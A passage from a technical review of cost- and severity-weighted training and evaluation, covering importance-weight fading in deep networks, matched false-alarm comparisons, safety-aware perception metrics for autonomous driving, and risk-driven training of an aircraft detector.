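Training with individual rather than average costs raised savings for all three models but slightly lowered AUROC, so a team choosing by AUROC would have picked a model that saved less. The two measures can move in opposite directions because AUROC counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, however much money is at stake. Among true positives, the models trained with average costs tended to give slightly lower scores to the more expensive cases. Training with individual costs reversed this, and for the neural network the rank correlation between score and cost rose from −0.10 to 0.16.

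This experiment had no unweighted model, but in the same group's comparison described earlier, giving unweighted networks a separate threshold for each case improved savings by about as much as including individual costs in the loss did here. Vanderschueren and colleagues concluded from that comparison that how a system uses costs in its decisions generally matters more than the training loss. This favours thresholds if the system knows the stakes of each case when it decides.

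### Weights that fade during training

In large networks, long training can erase the effect of a weight. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of dogs to 256:1 in favour of cats. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect.

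The models also came to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models gave the same answer for a test image. Models trained with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. Byrd and Lipton computed the first figure from majority votes over nine runs for each weighting, which favors agreement, but it still shows that the weighting caused little lasting disagreement.

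The explanation is that a large network can classify every training image correctly, so it has no errors to trade against one another. After that point, its loss keeps falling only because its scores keep growing. For a correctly classified example with a large score s in the right direction, cross-entropy is about e⁻ˢ. A weight of w changes this to

w × e⁻ˢ = e^−(s − log w),

which is the loss the example would have without a weight if its score were lower by log w. Even for a weight of 256 this shift is only 5.5, and it matters less and less as the scores grow.

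Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved this intuition in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. If a straight boundary can separate the training data, a linear model's boundary approaches the one with the widest gap to the nearest examples, and the weights affect only how quickly it gets there. Progress is very slow, because the proven bound on the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t training steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. If the data are not separable, the weights do affect where the linear model's boundary ends up. For nonlinear networks, Xu and colleagues prove a similar result about the width of the gap, assuming very weak regularisation and no bias terms (the constants that layers normally add to their outputs).

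In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment with weights of up to 128 to 1 and three runs per setting. The differences between weightings had disappeared by about the 230th pass through the data. Vo also trained two models on points arranged in two interlocking crescents. Logistic regression, which can draw only a straight line, could not separate the crescents, and its final boundary depended on the weights. The weights did not affect the final boundary of a small neural network, which separated the crescents completely. The theory predicts this difference between limited and flexible models.

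In practice, training often stops well before the effect of weighting disappears. Developers usually fine-tune BERT, a language model, for three or four passes, but in Byrd and Lipton's experiments the most heavily weighted versions needed more than 100 to settle. Autor and colleagues also got their best results within the first ten passes, so fading probably doesn't explain why weighted training did worse in their experiments.

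Regularisation also influences how much effect the weights have. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Vo confirmed both findings on balanced data, but on imbalanced data the L2 penalty made no difference. A severity weight is therefore hard to interpret, because a weight of 9 can produce quite different operating points depending on the penalty and the number of training passes, which are unrelated to harm. A team that uses weights has to measure the resulting miss and false-alarm rates instead of assuming that the model reflects the ratio it was given.

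Removing examples had a more lasting effect than weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the network permanently favoured the other, and weighting did not correct this. Discarding images, unlike weighting them, changes which examples the network has to separate.

Developers can also retrain only a network's last layer, which is a much simpler model. For this case, *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) shows mathematically that weights reduce the error rate of the worse-served class when the classes are only mildly separated, but the unweighted model does better when the separation is large. The comparison does not adjust the unweighted model's threshold, so it can't show whether doing so would have worked as well as the weights.

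### Comparing models at the same false-alarm rate

Severity weights almost always increase the share of dangerous cases that a model catches, because they make it raise the alarm more readily. Lowering the alarm threshold of an unweighted model has the same effect. To find out whether the weights made the model better at telling dangerous cases from safe ones, developers have to compare the weighted and unweighted models at the same false-alarm rate.

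*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (Ferzana, 2026) shows how much this can change a result. The task was to predict, from one second of sensor data, whether a simulated robot would have a navigation failure in the next five seconds. Straying from the path had a cost of 1, a near miss 5 and a collision 25. Each training example had a weight of 1 + 2 × cost, so an uneventful example had a weight of 1 and a near miss 11. The main simulation produced no collisions, so the severe events in the table are all near misses. The table gives results for logistic regression. Missed cost is the total cost of the failures the model missed, averaged over the test sets.

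| Method | Recall of severe events | False-alarm rate | Missed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balancing weights only | 0.851 | 0.143 | 1,940 |
| Standard model with a moved threshold | 0.918 | 0.237 | 1,044 |
| Fixed severity weights | 0.985 | 0.333 | 313 |
| Adaptive severity weights | 0.998 | 0.499 | 82 |

The adaptive weights also increase with the robot's speed, its closeness to obstacles and the uncertainty of its sensors. Each method has higher recall and lower missed cost than the one above it, but it also has a higher false-alarm rate, and missed cost does not count false alarms. With fixed severity weights, AUROC for failures of all kinds fell from 0.943 to 0.934, so the model's overall ranking became slightly worse.

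Moving from class-balancing to fixed severity weights cut missed cost by 1,627 per test set but added about 1,140 false alarms among 6,000 uneventful examples. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of a false alarm, which the study does not set. Ferzana had discarded roughly eight in nine uneventful examples before testing, so at their natural frequency the increase would be about 10,300 false alarms. At that frequency, the severity weights reduce total cost only if a false alarm costs less than about 0.16, or a sixth of the cost of missing a path deviation.

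Ferzana compared adaptive and fixed severity weights at equal false-alarm rates. Ferzana set aside a fifth of the training episodes to choose a threshold for each model that would give the target rate, then applied those thresholds unchanged, once, to the test episodes. At a false-alarm rate of about 0.333, recall was 0.986 with adaptive weights and 0.984 with fixed weights. As Ferzana points out, the large advantage of adaptive weights in the table came almost entirely from raising more alarms.

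This matched test included neither an unweighted model nor the class-balanced one, so it can't show whether severity weights improve on simply changing the threshold. A rough estimate is possible from the table, where recall rose by 0.067 and the false-alarm rate by 0.094 between the first two rows. If recall kept rising at that pace, it would reach 0.986 at a false-alarm rate of 0.333, about the same as with fixed severity weights. Recall gains usually shrink as the false-alarm rate rises, so changing the threshold alone would probably give somewhat lower recall. The advantage of the weights could be anywhere from nothing to several percentage points of recall.

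Research on decision-focused training gives another reason to suspect that cost-based losses often act like a change of threshold. *Performance and Interaction Assessment of Neural Network Architectures and Bivariate Smart Predict-Then-Optimize* compares squared error with a loss based on the cost of the resulting decisions. Well-tuned networks learned very similar patterns from the inputs under both losses, and changing the loss mainly affected the layers' bias terms. In a classifier's final layer, changing the bias shifts every raw score by the same amount, which is equivalent to moving the threshold.

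Ferzana also changed the robot's controller so that 108 of 600 episodes ended in a collision. Recall of collisions rose from 0.850 with class-balancing weights to 0.966 with fixed severity weights and 0.984 with adaptive ones. The false-alarm rate also rose, from 0.235 to 0.413 and 0.799. With adaptive weights, the robot would get a warning in about four out of five uneventful moments, and Ferzana considers the fixed weights more practical for most uses.

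Severity weights improved more flexible models only slightly. In the main simulation, gradient boosting caught 99.8% of severe events without severity weights and nearly 100% with them. Random forests went from 99.4% to 99.9%. Logistic regression gained far more, as expected of a model that can draw only a straight boundary. But switching from logistic regression to gradient boosting reduced missed cost from 1,940 to 24 and produced fewer false alarms, while adding adaptive severity weights to logistic regression reduced missed cost to 82 and produced more false alarms.

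## Driving-data studies of severity-aware perception metrics and losses

An object detector for a car has a harder task than the classifiers in most of the experiments above. It must find every object in a scene, draw a box around each one and attach a confidence score. Evaluators usually measure its success by average precision. They rank the detections by confidence, plot precision against recall as they move down the list, and take the area under the curve. Every object counts equally towards the result.

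Perception errors that are penalised equally can place very different demands on a car. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second through a scene with ten other cars, and two detectors each find nine of them with no false detections. Precision stays at 1 until recall reaches 0.9, so both have an average precision of 0.9. Detector A has missed a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane, while detector B has missed a stationary car 10 metres ahead in the same lane. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) use a similar comparison to make this point in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*.

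Several research groups have designed metrics to separate such cases. Most measure how close or urgent the missed object is, and very few estimate how badly anyone would be hurt.

### Comparing planned paths

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, measured a detector's errors by their effect on a planner. Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and the objects detected over the past two seconds. For each quarter-second of the next four seconds, it gives a probability that the car will be in each 0.3-metre square of the road ahead. They trained it on 1.2 million recorded trajectories, then ran it once with the true objects and once with the detector's. The planning KL-divergence, or PKL, is

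PKL = the sum, over future times and positions x, of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P(x) is the probability of position x given the true objects and Q(x) is its probability given the detected ones. A perfect detector scores 0.

Suppose there are only two outcomes, stopping and driving on, and the planner gives stopping a probability of 0.9 when it has all the true objects. Without the parked car, this might become 0.88, a divergence of 0.002, and without the car directly ahead it might become 0.1, a divergence of 1.76. Detector B's miss then counts several hundred times as much as detector A's.

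Philion and colleagues tested PKL on nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. When they deleted five vehicles at a time from the true objects, PKL got worse if the deleted vehicles were nearer or faster, while the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) hardly changed. NDS combines average precision with errors in the position, size, heading and speed of the detected objects. The researchers also showed online workers pairs of flawed detections that the two metrics ranked differently. In 79% of 730 responses, workers chose the one PKL ranked worse as the more dangerous. This is modest evidence, because some of the workers' comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task, and the responses are opinions rather than crash data.

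*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) compared PKL and average precision for three detectors. Both metrics ranked the detectors in the same order, but they diverged in dense traffic, at higher speeds, in rain and at night. One detector's average precision was 0.49 when the car was stationary and 0.51 in the slowest band of moving speeds, but its PKL rose from 0.13 to 1.35. A stationary car often stays still even when its detector misses objects.

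A change of plan is an imperfect sign of danger. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) describes cases in which false objects close to the car greatly changed the costs a planner calculated, yet the resulting behaviour, and therefore PKL, hardly changed. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes taking both the mean and the median of PKL over a data set, but the median would hide a rare, catastrophic miss. PKL also doesn't estimate injury, so missing a pedestrian and missing a traffic cone receive the same score if they change the plan equally.

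### Adding injury severity

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, do include injury. Their metric gives each object a weight equal to its criticality, meaning how necessary it is to detect the object, times the severity of a possible collision. For pedestrians, severity comes from a statistical model of real accidents:

P(killed or seriously injured) = σ(−2.9893 + 0.0013V² + 0.0286A),

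where V is the vehicle's speed, A is the pedestrian's age and σ is the logistic function. If V is in km/h, a 40-year-old has a probability of 0.80 at 50 km/h and 0.34 at 30 km/h. A companion formula gives the probability of death, which is 0.05 at 50 km/h. For collisions between vehicles, a different model uses relative speed and the direction of impact.

The metric converts these probabilities into a severity score from 0 to 1. Collisions that are more likely than not to kill score between 0.8 and 1. Those more likely than not to cause at least serious injury, but not death, score between 0.4 and 0.8. The pedestrian collision above scores 0.64 at 50 km/h and about 0.27 at 30 km/h, so the faster collision counts 2.4 times as much. The score bands match the metric's five safety levels and are not based on a judgement of how much worse death is than injury. A certain death counts at most 2.5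 times as much as a probable serious injury, which many safety engineers would consider too little.

Criticality depends mainly on time to collision (TTC), the number of seconds until two objects would meet:

criticality = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5))).

Detector B's missed car is one second away, so its criticality is 0.99. To catch near misses, the metric also applies this curve to the time until the closest encounter and to the distance at that moment, using 4.5 metres instead of 2.5 seconds for the distance. It then keeps the largest value. Detector A's parked car is five seconds away, but if the moving car will pass 3.5 metres from it, its criticality is 0.95, so the published formula gives the two misses almost the same criticality.

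Finally, the metric combines all the objects in a frame, giving the worst a multiplier of 16, the second worst 4 and the rest 1:

object score = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …),

where w is an object's weight and c its criticality. For a perfect detector to score 1, detected objects must add nothing to the top line. If the only object is the missed pedestrian at 50 km/h, with a criticality of 1, the score is 0.36. Adding two correctly detected cars with criticalities of 0.9 and 0.2 raises it to 0.48. The metric's own scale describes that level as a "low probability of minor injuries", although the pedestrian would have an 80% chance of death or serious injury if hit. The object score also has no term for phantom objects, so it cannot penalise needless braking.

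Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 159 collision scenarios from DeepAccident, a synthetic driving data set. They simulated sensor errors instead of using a trained detector. In one scenario, the car approached an intersection without detecting a vehicle coming from the left. Over 28 frames, EPSM's object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. The study did not test whether EPSM predicts a detector's collisions better than F1 does.

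Pedestrians make criticality harder to calculate because they can turn at any moment. In *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) labelled 5.46 million objects in DeepAccident as critical or not. Time to collision identified only 3% of the critical pedestrians. A new metric, which checks whether the areas that the pedestrian and the car could reach overlap, identified 45%, and 96% of the pedestrians it flagged were critical according to the labels. But the labels come from rules, one of which uses a similar zone around each pedestrian, and this may favour the new metric. A random forest trained on the labels reproduced them with an F1 of 0.94 across all types of road user, but the researchers chose its decision threshold on the test data. Both the labels and the new metric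 describe the chance of an encounter and don't measure how severe the resulting injury would be.

### Measuring the braking that an error demands

Kaul and colleagues calculate how hard the car would have to brake. For an object at distance R that the car is approaching at a constant closing speed Δv, the required deceleration is

a = Δv² / (2 × (R − Δv × t)),

where t is a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. Detector B's missed car requires 100 / (2 × 7) = 7.1 m/s², which is emergency braking. Detector A's parked car would require at most 100 / (2 × 47) = 1.1 m/s², even if it were in the car's path. The Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) is the highest value reached while the detector is missing an object, with an adjustment if that object is itself speeding up or slowing down. Kaul and colleagues class values below 2 as safe and above 6 as imminent danger, so MDR clearly separates the two misses.

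For phantom objects, the metric is False Speed Reduction (FSR), the phantom's duration multiplied by the average braking it requires. In one nuScenes scene, a phantom that lasted 12 seconds and required 1.46 m/s² of braking had an FSR of 17.5 m/s. Another required 6.4 m/s² but lasted only 1.5 seconds, for an FSR of 9.5 m/s. FSR is more useful for ranking phantoms than for predicting lost speed. The highest value on nuScenes was 200 m/s (720 km/h), equal to 20 seconds of braking at the metric's upper limit. The recorded car kept driving, so the metric continued to count required braking long after a car that braked would have stopped.

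The two metrics can favour different detectors. For cars in nuScenes, a system using the AB3DMOT tracker accumulated 60,242 m/s of FSR, against 4,723 m/s for BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras. But BEVFusion had the higher total MDR, 9,766 against 7,550 m/s². Choosing between the detectors requires weighting one metric against the other, and neither metric provides that weight. Part of the difference may reflect the detectors' operating points. Kaul and colleagues kept all detections with a confidence above 0.1, and they acknowledge that this cut-off isn't equivalent for detectors with different calibration. With this cut-off, BEVFusion found 60% of the cars and the AB3DMOT system 70%.

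Before scoring an error, the method checks whether the car and the object could collide within five seconds. The check allows for a range of plausible accelerations but ignores lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars that MDR rated as critical were outside the car's path, typically by more than 20 metres. A stricter check, based on a single predicted path for each vehicle, reduced the scored misses from 12,446 to 303. Kaul and colleagues recommend the metrics for finding errors worth reviewing, not for certifying safety.

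| Metric | Main inputs | Result | Injury severity included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKL | map, objects, trained planner | difference between planned paths | no |
| EPSM object score | time to collision, distance, speed, object type, pedestrian's age | score from 0 to 1 | yes |
| Pedestrian criticality | positions, speeds, possible movements | critical or not | no |
| MDR | distance, speed and acceleration of a missed object | hardest braking required | no |
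| FSR | distance, speed and duration of a phantom | needless loss of speed | no |

### Checking the metrics against collisions

In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested which metrics correlate with driving outcomes in a simulator. They trained eight lidar detectors, saved each one halfway through training and at the end, and had all 16 versions drive the same 36 routes with the same planner. The table shows how strongly each metric correlated with the number of collisions, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

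| Metric | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|
| Average distance between planned paths | 0.770 |
| Average precision | 0.903 |
| NDS | 0.907 |
| Average precision weighted by closeness | 0.955 |

The first metric compares the path planned from the true objects with the path planned from the detected ones, much as PKL does, and it had the weakest correlation in the table. Weighting each object by the inverse of its distance worked best, but it weakened the correlation with the simulator's overall driving score, which also rewards finishing the route. Schreier and colleagues suggest that this weighting favours defensive cars. They did not test PKL itself, and they used only one planner, so another planner might give a different ranking. The half-trained detectors probably also made the test easier for every metric, because they differed more in quality than the finished detectors a team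 would normally compare.

### Training boxes to cover the object

Once a metric is a formula, developers can try to train on it. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) did this in *USC* for the boxes a detector predicts. The standard measure of a box is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true boxes divided by their combined volume. They consider it more important for safety that the predicted box covers the whole object, so they use intersection over ground truth (IoGT), the overlap divided by the volume of the true box. Seen from above, a 6-by-3-metre predicted box around a 4-by-2-metre car has an IoU of only 0.44 but an IoGT of 1.

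A detector trained only on IoGT would have no reason to keep its boxes small, and oversized boxes could make a car brake for objects beside its path. The training loss is therefore a mixture:

loss = 0.8 × ordinary position and size loss + 0.2 × (1 − IoGT).

Liao and colleagues fine-tuned PGD, a camera-based detector, on part of nuScenes. They did this five times with this safety loss and five times with the ordinary loss. They scored the results with USC, a related safety metric that measures how fully a box covers the object in the camera's view and penalises boxes placed too far away. The average USC score was 75.69 with the ordinary loss and 78.54 with the safety loss. NDS was practically unchanged, going from 50.68 to 50.88.

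Compared with the original PGD model, the USC score rose only slightly for pedestrians (from 0.728 to 0.732), cars (0.811 to 0.813) and trucks (0.803 to 0.805). The overall average rose by more than 0.03, so nearly all of that gain must have come from the other object classes, such as buses, barriers and traffic cones.

In a partly independent test, the researchers put the ten fine-tuned detectors and two baselines into a simulated car with automatic braking, and ran 100 parking manoeuvres with each while a pedestrian crossed the driveway. Collision rates had a correlation of 0.806 with NDS and 0.925 with the average of NDS and USC, and the models with higher safety scores generally had fewer collisions. With only 12 models, these correlations are uncertain. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the NDS correlation is about 0.43 to 0.94, which includes 0.925. The paper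 does not give separate collision rates for the two losses, so the size of any reduction is unknown.

The natural alternative is to train normally and enlarge the boxes afterwards, which would be the equivalent of ex post weighting for boxes. Liao and colleagues mention this kind of post-processing as a possible addition, but they did not compare it with their loss.

### A loss for endangered pedestrians

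Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, changed the part of the loss that teaches a detector whether a pedestrian is present. They started with focal loss, a common variant of cross-entropy that reduces the influence of examples the detector already handles well. For a pedestrian to whom the detector gives probability p, it is

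focal loss = −α × (1 − p)² × log p,

where α is a constant. They replaced the exponent 2 with 2 − κ, where κ runs from 0 for an irrelevant pedestrian to 1 for the most endangered:

κ = (2 × collision criticality + distance criticality) / 3.

Distance criticality is 1 − (d/d_max)² for a pedestrian at distance d, and collision criticality applies the same curve to the earliest time the pedestrian and the car could collide. The distance term is necessary because a slow car can be very close to someone even when the time to collision is long. Neither term includes the likely injury.

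The new exponent multiplies the original loss by 1/(1 − p)^κ. For the most endangered pedestrian, that factor is 10 when p is 0.9, 2 when p is 0.5 and only 1.1 when p is 0.1. The loss gives the most extra weight to endangered pedestrians the detector already recognises, and very little to those it confidently misses. It may help with borderline cases, but it is poorly suited to correcting the worst errors.

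Lyssenko and colleagues trained two detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, on front-camera images from nuScenes. They defined the critical zone as less than 20 metres away and less than 1.7 seconds from a possible collision.

| Model and loss | Recall in critical zone | Average precision | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, focal loss | 0.881 | 0.441 | 0.782 |
| RetinaNet, safety-adapted | 0.906 | 0.440 | 0.778 |
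| FCOS, focal loss | 0.918 | 0.476 | 0.316 |
| FCOS, safety-adapted | 0.950 | 0.474 | 0.322 |

The critical zone contained only 159 labelled pedestrians, so the gains amount to about four more detections for RetinaNet and five for FCOS. The paper reports no repeated runs, and differences this small could easily come from random variation in training. In a control experiment with the exponent lowered to 1 for all pedestrians, recall in the critical zone was 0.899 for RetinaNet and 0.830 for FCOS. This suggests that giving all pedestrians extra weight does not explain the gains, but the large drop for FCOS also shows how much results can change from one run to another.

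Precision was nearly constant, so the safety-adapted models did not simply raise many more alarms overall. They could still have raised more in the critical zone, where the researchers could not calculate precision. Weighting by distance alone gave the same critical recall as the full formula for both detectors. Schreier and colleagues similarly found that closeness was hard to improve on.

Lyssenko and colleagues measured the improvement in a critical zone defined by the same two quantities as the training weight, so they did not test it with an independent safety measure. They also did not compare a detector trained with their loss to an ordinary detector that uses a lower confidence threshold for nearby pedestrians.

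### Weighting the near side of an object

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, returned to boxes with a more graded measure. Their ego-centric IoU, or EC-IoU, gives each point in the true box a weight of

(distance from the car to the box's centre / distance from the car to the point)^α.

For a truck centred 10 metres ahead, with its near end 7 metres away and its far end 13, an α of 2 gives the near end a weight of 2.0 and the far end 0.6. With an α of 4, the weights are 4.2 and 0.35. Training pulls the predicted box towards the car because leaving the near end uncovered is penalised more heavily than leaving the far end uncovered. The weights depend only on distance, so a pedestrian and a parked truck at the same distance get the same weights.

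The researchers fine-tuned PGD and a second camera-based detector, PETR, with EC-IoU on nuScenes, and compared them with versions that had the same amount of extra training on the original loss. They also added EC-IoU to the training of SparseDrive, an end-to-end model that learns detection and path planning together. The table gives averages over three runs for PGD and PETR and ten for SparseDrive, with α set to 4.

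| Model | EC-IoU score, original loss | EC-IoU score, new loss | Ordinary accuracy, original loss | Ordinary accuracy, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.397 | 0.405 | 46.86 (average precision) | 47.62 |
| PETR | 0.360 | 0.365 | 52.07 (NDS) | 52.52 |
| SparseDrive | 0.425 | 0.433 | 52.43 (NDS) | 51.46 |

Training a model on EC-IoU should raise its EC-IoU score, and the gains here are small. The average of NDS and USC also rose, from 64.19 to 65.36 for PGD and from 64.10 to 64.79 for PETR. USC has a different formula from the training loss, but it comes from the same group and also gives higher scores for covering an object's near side, so it is only a partly independent check.

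SparseDrive provides better evidence. The share of its planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.086% with an α of 2, and to 0.078% with an α of 4, a 30% reduction from the original rate. The new loss applied only to the bounding boxes, so it did not directly optimize the collision rate. Overall detection accuracy fell by about one point of NDS and tracking became slightly worse, so a team that chose models by NDS would have rejected the version with fewer collisions.

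The absolute change is tiny, however. The nuScenes validation data contain about 6,000 samples, so if each gives one planned path, collisions fell from roughly seven to five per run. The paper reports averages but not the variation between runs. The test is also open-loop, because the other road users are recordings and cannot react to the planned path. The experiment did not test SparseDrive with an ordinary IoU loss added, so the benefit could come partly from training on box overlap in general. Collisions fell further at the higher α, though, which is some evidence that the emphasis on the near side matters.

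In a third test, Liao and colleagues used EC-IoU only for evaluation, on detectors that combine a car's sensors with roadside ones. The data came from TUMTraf, recorded at an intersection near Munich. With lidar alone, adding roadside sensors raised average precision for objects visible from the car from 57.0 to 67.5. When a detection had to reach the same minimum EC-IoU instead of IoU to count as correct, adding them raised it only from 55.1 to 55.8. The combined system tended to place objects slightly too far from the car. With both cameras and lidar, it kept most of its advantage under EC-IoU, scoring 68.4 against 60.9 for the car's sensors alone. The researchers suggest that training with EC-IoU could correct the bias, but they have not tried it on these models.

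They also estimate that roadside sensors could cut collisions at an intersection with some automated vehicles from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. They calculated this reduction rather than measuring it in a test, assuming that perception scores and collisions have a linear relationship and a correlation of −0.8. With a lower starting collision rate, the same formula gives zero collisions when roadside sensors are added.

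### Whether confidence scores stayed calibrated

None of the three training studies measured calibration. Their accuracy scores cannot be used to infer it, because average precision, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidence scores.

The risk is most direct for Lyssenko and colleagues' loss, which trains the confidence score itself. Focal loss is not a proper loss even before their change. If α is left out, a detector that cannot tell apart a group of cases with a true probability of 0.2 minimises focal loss by outputting about 0.37. Setting κ to 1 for the pedestrians in that group raises that output only to 0.39, so most of the distortion comes from the original focal loss. The two box losses do not change the target for the confidence score, but confidence and box position usually depend on shared network layers, so fine-tuning could shift the scores in either direction.

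A team could check this on held-out data, but it should test near and distant objects separately, because overconfidence at close range and underconfidence farther away could cancel out in the overall figure.

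## Closed-loop simulation of perception trained on downstream risk

Distance and time to collision are only proxies for harm. A team with a simulator can measure harm more directly by feeding a detector's mistake into a simulated system, letting the controller react, and adding up the harm that follows. The team can then include this total in the training loss or use it to choose which images to collect. A closed-loop test, in which the simulated vehicle acts on the trained detector's output and the detector's errors affect what happens next, shows whether the system became safer.

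### From a perception error to its future cost

*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to an aircraft that uses a camera to detect other aircraft. The controller can order a climb or descent at 8 metres per second when the detector finds another aircraft, but does nothing when the detector misses it.

They start with an error model, a simple substitute for the detector. To build it, they ran an ordinary detector on 10,000 simulated images, recorded which aircraft it missed, and fitted a small network that estimates the probability of detection from the difference in altitude and the time left before the aircraft meet. They can then simulate the consequences of a miss without rendering images.

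The next step is the risk function, ρ(s, ε), which is the future cost of making error ε in state s, assuming the controller acts on the wrong information now and later errors follow the error model. In the aircraft example, the cost is 150 minus the vertical separation in metres when the two aircraft pass, with a minimum of 0. A hazard analysis could supply severity ratings for the cost function. Corso and colleagues used separation alone, so a collision with an airliner would have the same cost as one with a small drone.

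The error model describes an existing detector, and the new one will make different mistakes. To allow for this, Corso and colleagues can replace the average future cost with conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst outcomes. A parameter α sets how many outcomes count: all of them at α = 0, the worst tenth at 0.9, and only the worst case at 1. Suppose that 100 simulated futures follow a miss, of which 95 have a cost of 10 and 5 have a cost of 100. The ordinary average is 14.5. At α = 0.9 the conditional value at risk is 55, because the worst ten futures include five of each kind.

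The risk then enters the training loss:

loss = L + λρ,

where L is the ordinary loss and λ sets the strength of the new term. A second example, a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright, shows what the term adds. If the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to one side, an ordinary loss penalises an estimate of 0.4 and an estimate of 0 equally. But at 0.4 the controller still pushes in the right direction, and at 0 it does not push at all. The risk term therefore steers the network's unavoidable errors towards the harmless side. If every error in a state has the same risk, the term has no effect on training there.

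Corso and colleagues also use the risk function to choose training images. Each state gets a sampling weight,

w(s) = the highest ρ(s, ε) for any error − ρ(s, 0),

which is the worst-case risk minus the risk with no error. The table works this out for two aircraft at the same altitude. It assumes, for simplicity, that the aircraft climbs at 8 metres per second from the moment of detection and that a miss delays detection by five seconds.

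| Time left | Separation if detected now | Separation after a miss | Risk with no error | Risk with a miss | Sampling weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8 m | 0 m | 142 | 150 | 8 |
| 10 s | 80 m | 40 m | 70 | 110 | 40 |
| 20 s | 160 m | 120 m | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 s | 320 m | 280 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one second left, the situation is extremely dangerous, but its weight is low because the aircraft will pass within a few metres whether or not the detector works. With 40 seconds left, a missed detection does no harm because there is time to recover. The weight is highest in the state where detection still determines the outcome. A weight based only on the severity of the collision would be the same in all four rows.

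### Results for the pendulum and the aircraft

For the pendulum, a small network estimated the angle and speed from noisy camera images. Corso and colleagues measured how many time steps passed before the pendulum leaned more than 45 degrees, in runs of at most 500 steps. With 10,000 training images, the risk-sensitive loss raised the mean time to failure from 234 to 492 steps. In a separate test with 50 training images, sampling by w(s) raised it from 152 to 500.

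Both figures are the best of five settings of α. The other settings gave between 391 and 489 steps for the loss and between 273 and 438 for the sampling. All beat their baselines, but the baseline for the sampling test had a standard error of 89 steps over five trials, so the size of that gain is uncertain. Performance fell when α was too high. Corso and colleagues suggest that when a model always assumes the worst outcome, no failure counts as preventable, so estimating any state accurately brings no benefit.

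The aircraft experiment compared four versions of YOLOv5, a standard detector, each trained on 10,000 images in three separate trials. Each version was tested in 1,000 simulated encounters that would end in a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft reacted. A near mid-air collision means passing within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally. The risk-sensitive loss alone reduced near-collisions slightly, risk-driven data alone reduced them by 33%, and the two together reduced them by 37%.

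This improvement barely shows up in ordinary accuracy scores. On 1,000 test images with aircraft at random positions, precision rose from 0.78 with the baseline to 0.79 with the combined method, and recall rose from 0.38 to 0.39.

Changing the data probably helped more than changing the loss because few of the uniformly sampled images showed the critical moments, and reweighting cannot add more. Risk-driven sampling also used 10,000 images, but it replaced many uninformative ones with new views of those moments.

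The sampling also made the training images more like the test encounters. The risk-driven images showed aircraft flying at 45 to 55 metres per second on courses within 60 degrees of head-on, the same ranges used in the test, while the baseline's images showed aircraft at random orientations. Some of the 33% may therefore come from this resemblance rather than from the risk weighting. A training set with the same speeds and courses but no risk weighting would have separated the two effects.

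Corso and colleagues considered whether their detectors had simply become more likely to report an aircraft, and took the steady precision as evidence against this. That evidence is incomplete because every test image contained an aircraft, which leaves false alarms in an empty sky largely untested. The risk function also does not penalize false alarms. Like most of the driving studies, this one did not compare its detectors with the ordinary detector at a lower threshold.

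### How the risk term shifts the detection score

The risk-sensitive loss needs a quantity that changes smoothly, and a detector that either reports an aircraft or doesn't gives it none. Corso and colleagues therefore apply the risk to the detection score p itself. When an aircraft is present, the term is

p × (risk if detected) + (1 − p) × (risk if missed).

This is linear in p, and adding it to cross-entropy makes the loss improper. The following short derivation is an illustration and not a result from their paper. Let k be λ times the gap between the two risks. For images that the detector cannot tell apart, with a true probability q of containing an aircraft, the expected loss is lowest where

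p − q = k × q × p(1 − p).

The right-hand side is positive, so the ideal score is always above the true probability. With q = 0.2 and k = 1, the equation becomes p² + 4p − 1 = 0, and p is about 0.24. With k = 9, p is 0.62, close to the 0.69 that a class weight of 9 produces.

In principle, the distortion can be reversed with q = p / (1 + k × p(1 − p)). But k depends on the altitude and timing, which the aircraft system receives only after a detection, when it interrogates the other aircraft electronically. This information, like the severity of a new post, comes too late to correct the score.

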